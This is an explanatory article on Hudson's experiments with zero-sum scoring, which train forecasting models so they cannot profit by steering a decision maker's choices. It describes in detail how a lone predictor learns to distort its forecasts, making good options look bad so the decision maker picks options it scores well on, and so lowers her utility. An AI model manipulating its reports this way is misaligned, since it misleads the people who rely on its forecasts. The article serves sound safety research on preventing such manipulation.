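Zero-sum scoring removes the incentive to exaggerate but does not protect against selection. If the board asked two predictors for forecasts and still replaced chiefs only in times of trouble, the honest forecasts would still be 0.4 and 0.7, and competition would even give the predictors an incentive to report them. A predictor that reported the average effect of replacement, 0.72, against a rival's 0.4 would expect to lose 0.102 under the Brier score each time the board replaced a chief.

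The problem doesn't arise in the theorems about zero-sum scoring, because they assume that the predictors all know the same things and that the decision maker chooses by a fixed rule that uses only their reports. The predictors then learn nothing new from her choice, so the forecast given an option is also the forecast of its effect. The problem returns if she consults her own knowledge after reading the forecasts, or if news that affects both her choice and the outcome arrives between the forecasts and the choice. Even a right of veto brings it back if she sometimes uses it for reasons the predictors can't see.

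The simplest solution is for the decision maker to tell the predictors everything she will use to choose before they report. If they know that the firm is in trouble, they forecast 0.4 for replacing the chief and 0.3 for keeping him, and the max rule selects replacement. If she can't tell them, she can ask for separate forecasts for each thing she might know, in this case four forecasts instead of two, and use the pair that applies. Where neither is possible, as with a doctor who can't put an impression of a patient into words, she can choose at random in some cases and score the predictors only on those.

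## Training experiments

The theorems identify a predictor's optimal reports, but a model that learns from its scores might never learn to give them. Hudson therefore ran two experiments in a toy environment. In the first, Hudson trained predictors in a setting that rewards manipulation, to see whether zero-sum scoring would prevent them from manipulating. In the second, Hudson took a predictor that had already learned to manipulate and tried to train it to stop.

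### The environment

The decision maker has eight options, and each leads to one of eight outcomes. Eight more variables describe the context. A neural network with random settings turns a context and an option into the true probabilities of the outcomes, so a predictor has 64 probabilities to learn for every context. The decision maker's values are random too. (Hudson's text describes them as values for the options, but the forecasts could then make no difference to her choice, so it presumably means the outcomes.)

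She chooses by softmax, so every option has some chance. If $u_a$ is the expected utility of option $a$ according to the forecasts, she takes it with probability

$$d_a=\frac{e^{k u_a}}{\sum_b e^{k u_b}},$$

where $k$ sets how strongly she favours the better options. Suppose she has only two options, with forecast success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and values success at 1. If $k$ is 10, she takes the first 92% of the time and the second 8%. When the predictors disagree, she believes the optimist, as under the optimistic-max rule.

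The predictors train on the logarithmic score. A training program adjusts a network by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's settings raises the score fastest. Normally the program would treat the decision maker's choice as fixed. Hudson had it also count each forecast's effect on that choice, as the simplest way to build manipulation into a toy environment.

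### How the gradient teaches manipulation

The expected score of a lone predictor is $\sum_a d_a\,s(p_a,q_a)$. Both factors depend on its forecasts, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\sum_a d_a\,\nabla s(p_a,q_a)\;+\;\sum_a s(p_a,q_a)\,\nabla d_a.$$

The first part makes the forecasts more accurate. The second makes the decision maker more likely to choose options on which the predictor scores well, whether or not they are good for her.

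In the earlier example, the two options have true success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and $k$ is 10. If training starts from honest forecasts, the accuracy part is zero at first, but the influence part isn't. The predictor's expected score is −0.693 on option 1 and −0.562 on option 2, so training lowers the forecast for option 1 and raises the one for option 2. This makes the forecast for option 1 less accurate, which widens the gap between the two scores and strengthens the push away from option 1. As she takes option 1 less often, the error lowers the predictor's expected score by less. Training settles when the forecasts reach about 0.06 and 0.35. By then, she takes option 2 in 95% of cases, and her chance of success has fallen from 48% to 26%, while the predictor's expected score has risen from −0.683 to −0.630.

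### Two ways to supply a rival

Zero-sum scoring needs a second predictor, and Hudson tried two ways of providing it without training a second network. The first was to score the predictor against a frozen copy of itself. The copy always makes the same forecasts as the predictor, but the training program treats the copy's forecasts as fixed when it computes the gradient.

If $\bar p_a$ is the copy's forecast for option $a$, the gradient becomes

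$$\sum_a d_a\,\nabla s(p_a,q_a)\;+\;\sum_a\big[s(p_a,q_a)-s(\bar p_a,q_a)\big]\nabla d_a.$$

The copy makes the same forecasts, so the difference in brackets is zero for every option and the influence part vanishes. This leaves only the accuracy part, which is what the program would follow if it ignored the forecasts' effect on her choice. This holds even if the forecasts are wrong, as long as the predictor and copy share the error. The error then lowers both scores equally, and the predictor still gains nothing by steering her.

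The other way uses dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. Two passes through the same network with different units switched off give two slightly different forecasts. Hudson scored each forecast against the other and updated the network once for each, holding the other fixed. Hudson meant the differences to show what happens when predictors disagree. Every model in the experiments used dropout, so that dropout alone couldn't explain a difference between them.

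### Preventing manipulation

The first experiment compared both zero-sum versions with training that had no safeguard. Hudson measured accuracy both weighted by how likely the decision maker was to take each option and with all eight options counted equally. Hudson also tracked the decision maker's utility during training.

The predictor without a safeguard became the most accurate of the three on the options the decision-maker took, but its accuracy over all options rose at first and then dropped sharply. Her utility stopped rising around then, while it kept rising under both zero-sum versions. Those two versions performed similarly, and their accuracy improved both on the options taken and over all options. The error bars show that each version's differences from the predictor without a safeguard were statistically significant in both utility and accuracy.

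Anyone who checked only the forecasts for the options taken would therefore have picked the manipulative predictor as the best. The decline appears only in the average over all options, which Hudson could calculate because the true probabilities came from a known network.

Hudson attributes the decline to the feedback in the two-option example. The worse the forecast for an option is, the more strongly training acts to keep that option from being chosen, and it works against corrections that would make the option more likely to be chosen.

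Options with high utility tended to have more predictable outcomes, because an option that spreads its probability evenly over good and bad outcomes can only have a middling value. As a result, even the zero-sum predictors were slightly more accurate on the options the decision maker took. A lone predictor's incentives therefore conflicted less with her interests than in the two-option example, but manipulation still lowered her utility.

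### Removing manipulation already learned

The second experiment starts from a predictor that already manipulates. Hudson trained it further with each zero-sum version and compared the results with a baseline that uses a stop-gradient, meaning that training ignores the forecasts' effect on the choice. Treutlein and Hudson had earlier studied stop-gradients for forecasts that aren't conditional on an option, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. In this experiment, the stop-gradient resembles training on historical data, where a forecast can't change what happened.

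The frozen copy behaved like the baseline, as expected from the algebra. The dropout version removed the manipulation faster, levelled off at higher accuracy and gave the decision maker more utility.

Hudson summarizes the results as showing that zero-sum training removes manipulation faster and more completely than taking away the incentive directly. Only the dropout version supports this, since the frozen copy amounts to taking away the incentive directly. The error bars also leave some doubt, because the dropout version's advantage is statistically significant over the baseline but not over the frozen copy, even though the baseline and the frozen copy have nearly the same gradient. The dropout version also updates the network twice where the others need one update, so extra training could explain some of its speed unless the comparison accounts for it.

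A manipulative predictor has made some options look so bad that the decision maker hardly ever takes them. The accuracy part of the gradient weights each option by its chance of being taken, so its forecasts for those options improve slowly. In the published paper, Hudson suggests that small disagreements between the two forecasters get training unstuck, because the more accurate forecaster gains if the decision maker takes the option.

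Suppose the true probability for option 1 is 0.5, and the two passes forecast 0.12 and 0.06. Both forecast 0.35 for option 2. The first pass is closer to the truth about option 1, so its expected score is 0.31 higher than the second's when she takes that option. The influence part now pushes the first pass's forecast for option 1 up, towards the truth. With $k$ at 10 and the optimistic rule, this adds about four-fifths to the push from accuracy alone.

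Another explanation, given in the preprint, is that the decision maker takes a wider range of options during training. Hudson presents both explanations as speculation, and both could be right. Lowering $k$ for the baseline could separate them, because the decision maker would then try more options without any competition between forecasts. If the baseline then caught up, the wider range of options would be enough to explain the result.

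The first explanation implies that the dropout version should lose some of its advantage if she decided by averaging the two forecasts. The less accurate pass would then gain by making option 1 less likely, and its influence would partly offset the other pass's.

### Changing the set-up

Hudson repeated the work with several changes and reports no major difference in the results:

- the decision maker averages the forecasts instead of taking the most favourable one;
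- she gives a chance only to options with above-median expected utility;
- the Brier score replaces the logarithmic score;
- more than two forecasts compete;
- the model first trains on historical data.

The second change matters most for the theory. The main theorem concerns a decision maker who always takes the best-looking option, but under softmax every forecast counts towards the score. The median rule is closer to the theorem's case because four of the eight options have no chance of being chosen, so their forecasts are not tested directly.

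It also meets the three conditions for partial randomization. If an excluded option's forecast changes but stays in the lower half, the four options in the upper half keep the same probabilities. The theory therefore predicts honest forecasts for the four options she might take.

Even so, the network's forecasts for the excluded options probably improve somewhat. An option that ranks in the lower half in one context may rank in the upper half in another, and what the network learns in the second context can improve its forecast in the first. This would not happen for an option that looked terrible in every context.

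Training of this kind can't extend to the max rule itself, because under that rule a small change in a forecast almost never changes the choice. The influence part of the gradient is therefore zero except exactly where two options tie. A lone predictor would then have no gradient towards manipulation, even though a large lie could still raise its score. Testing zero-sum scoring against such lies would require predictors that search for the report with the best expected score, or a process that selects whole models by their scores.

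### How far the evidence goes

The good result for the frozen copy was almost certain in advance, because the predictor is doing ordinary supervised learning once the influence part of the gradient has vanished. The experiment mainly confirms that this works in the toy environment. The result for the lone predictor is more informative, since we can't tell from the algebra how much manipulation harms the decision maker when her values are random.

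Hudson built the influence into the gradient, so the experiment doesn't show that manipulation would arise on its own. Building it in requires knowing how the decision maker's choice depends on the forecasts. Developers usually don't know this, and those who did could leave the influence out, as the baseline does. Zero-sum scoring would be more useful where the influence isn't a separate part of the gradient that developers can remove, for example if a model has learned to search for high-scoring reports. Neither experiment includes such a model.

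The evidence on disagreement is also weaker than it may appear. In a progress report on Manifund, a website through which donors fund research, Hudson wrote that the results hold even if predictors have access to different information. The same report describes two dropout versions of one model as having identical information, which seems more accurate. Dropout makes their forecasts differ at random, so averaged over many draws they are equally accurate on every option, and neither has a consistent weakness that the other could exploit. Private information causes trouble when the differences last, as with the film recommender that always underrates *Pulp Fiction*. Hiding some of the context variables from one predictor and different ones from the other could test that case.

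Hudson's original plan on Manifund was broader than what was carried out. It included experiments with predictors that have incomplete information, models trained to act as market makers, and evidence from a wide range of scenarios. Volunteers were supposed to run the experiments, but that arrangement produced nothing usable, so Hudson learned the machine learning needed and ran them alone, with Dan Valentine reviewing the code.

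No published test of the method on a language model has come to light, nor has any replication or larger experiment from 2025 or 2026. In July 2026 the ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, listed nothing by Hudson after *Joint Scoring Rules*. The most closely related recent work is a talk by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2026), *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, on when correct conditional forecasts exist and how to elicit them.

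The published paper calls for tests in more complex environments, especially with real-world data. Elsewhere Hudson has been less enthusiastic, arguing that experiments on the models of the time could reveal only so much because the theory is meant for models that pursue goals more deliberately. Hudson has also considered mixing decision problems into a language model's ordinary training, with simpler AI systems making the choices because human decisions would cost too much. The model might learn to avoid manipulation only in those problems, though Hudson thinks that would be a somewhat unnatural thing for it to learn.

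Hudson has proposed an experiment to address the objection that the influence was built in. A developer would train a population of predictors and keep those with the best scores, without running a gradient through anyone's choice. If manipulation emerged, the developer would use the surviving predictors' forecasts to train a second model, with people rating the forecast outcomes of its actions. Hudson expects the second model would learn to do what is predictable instead of what people want.
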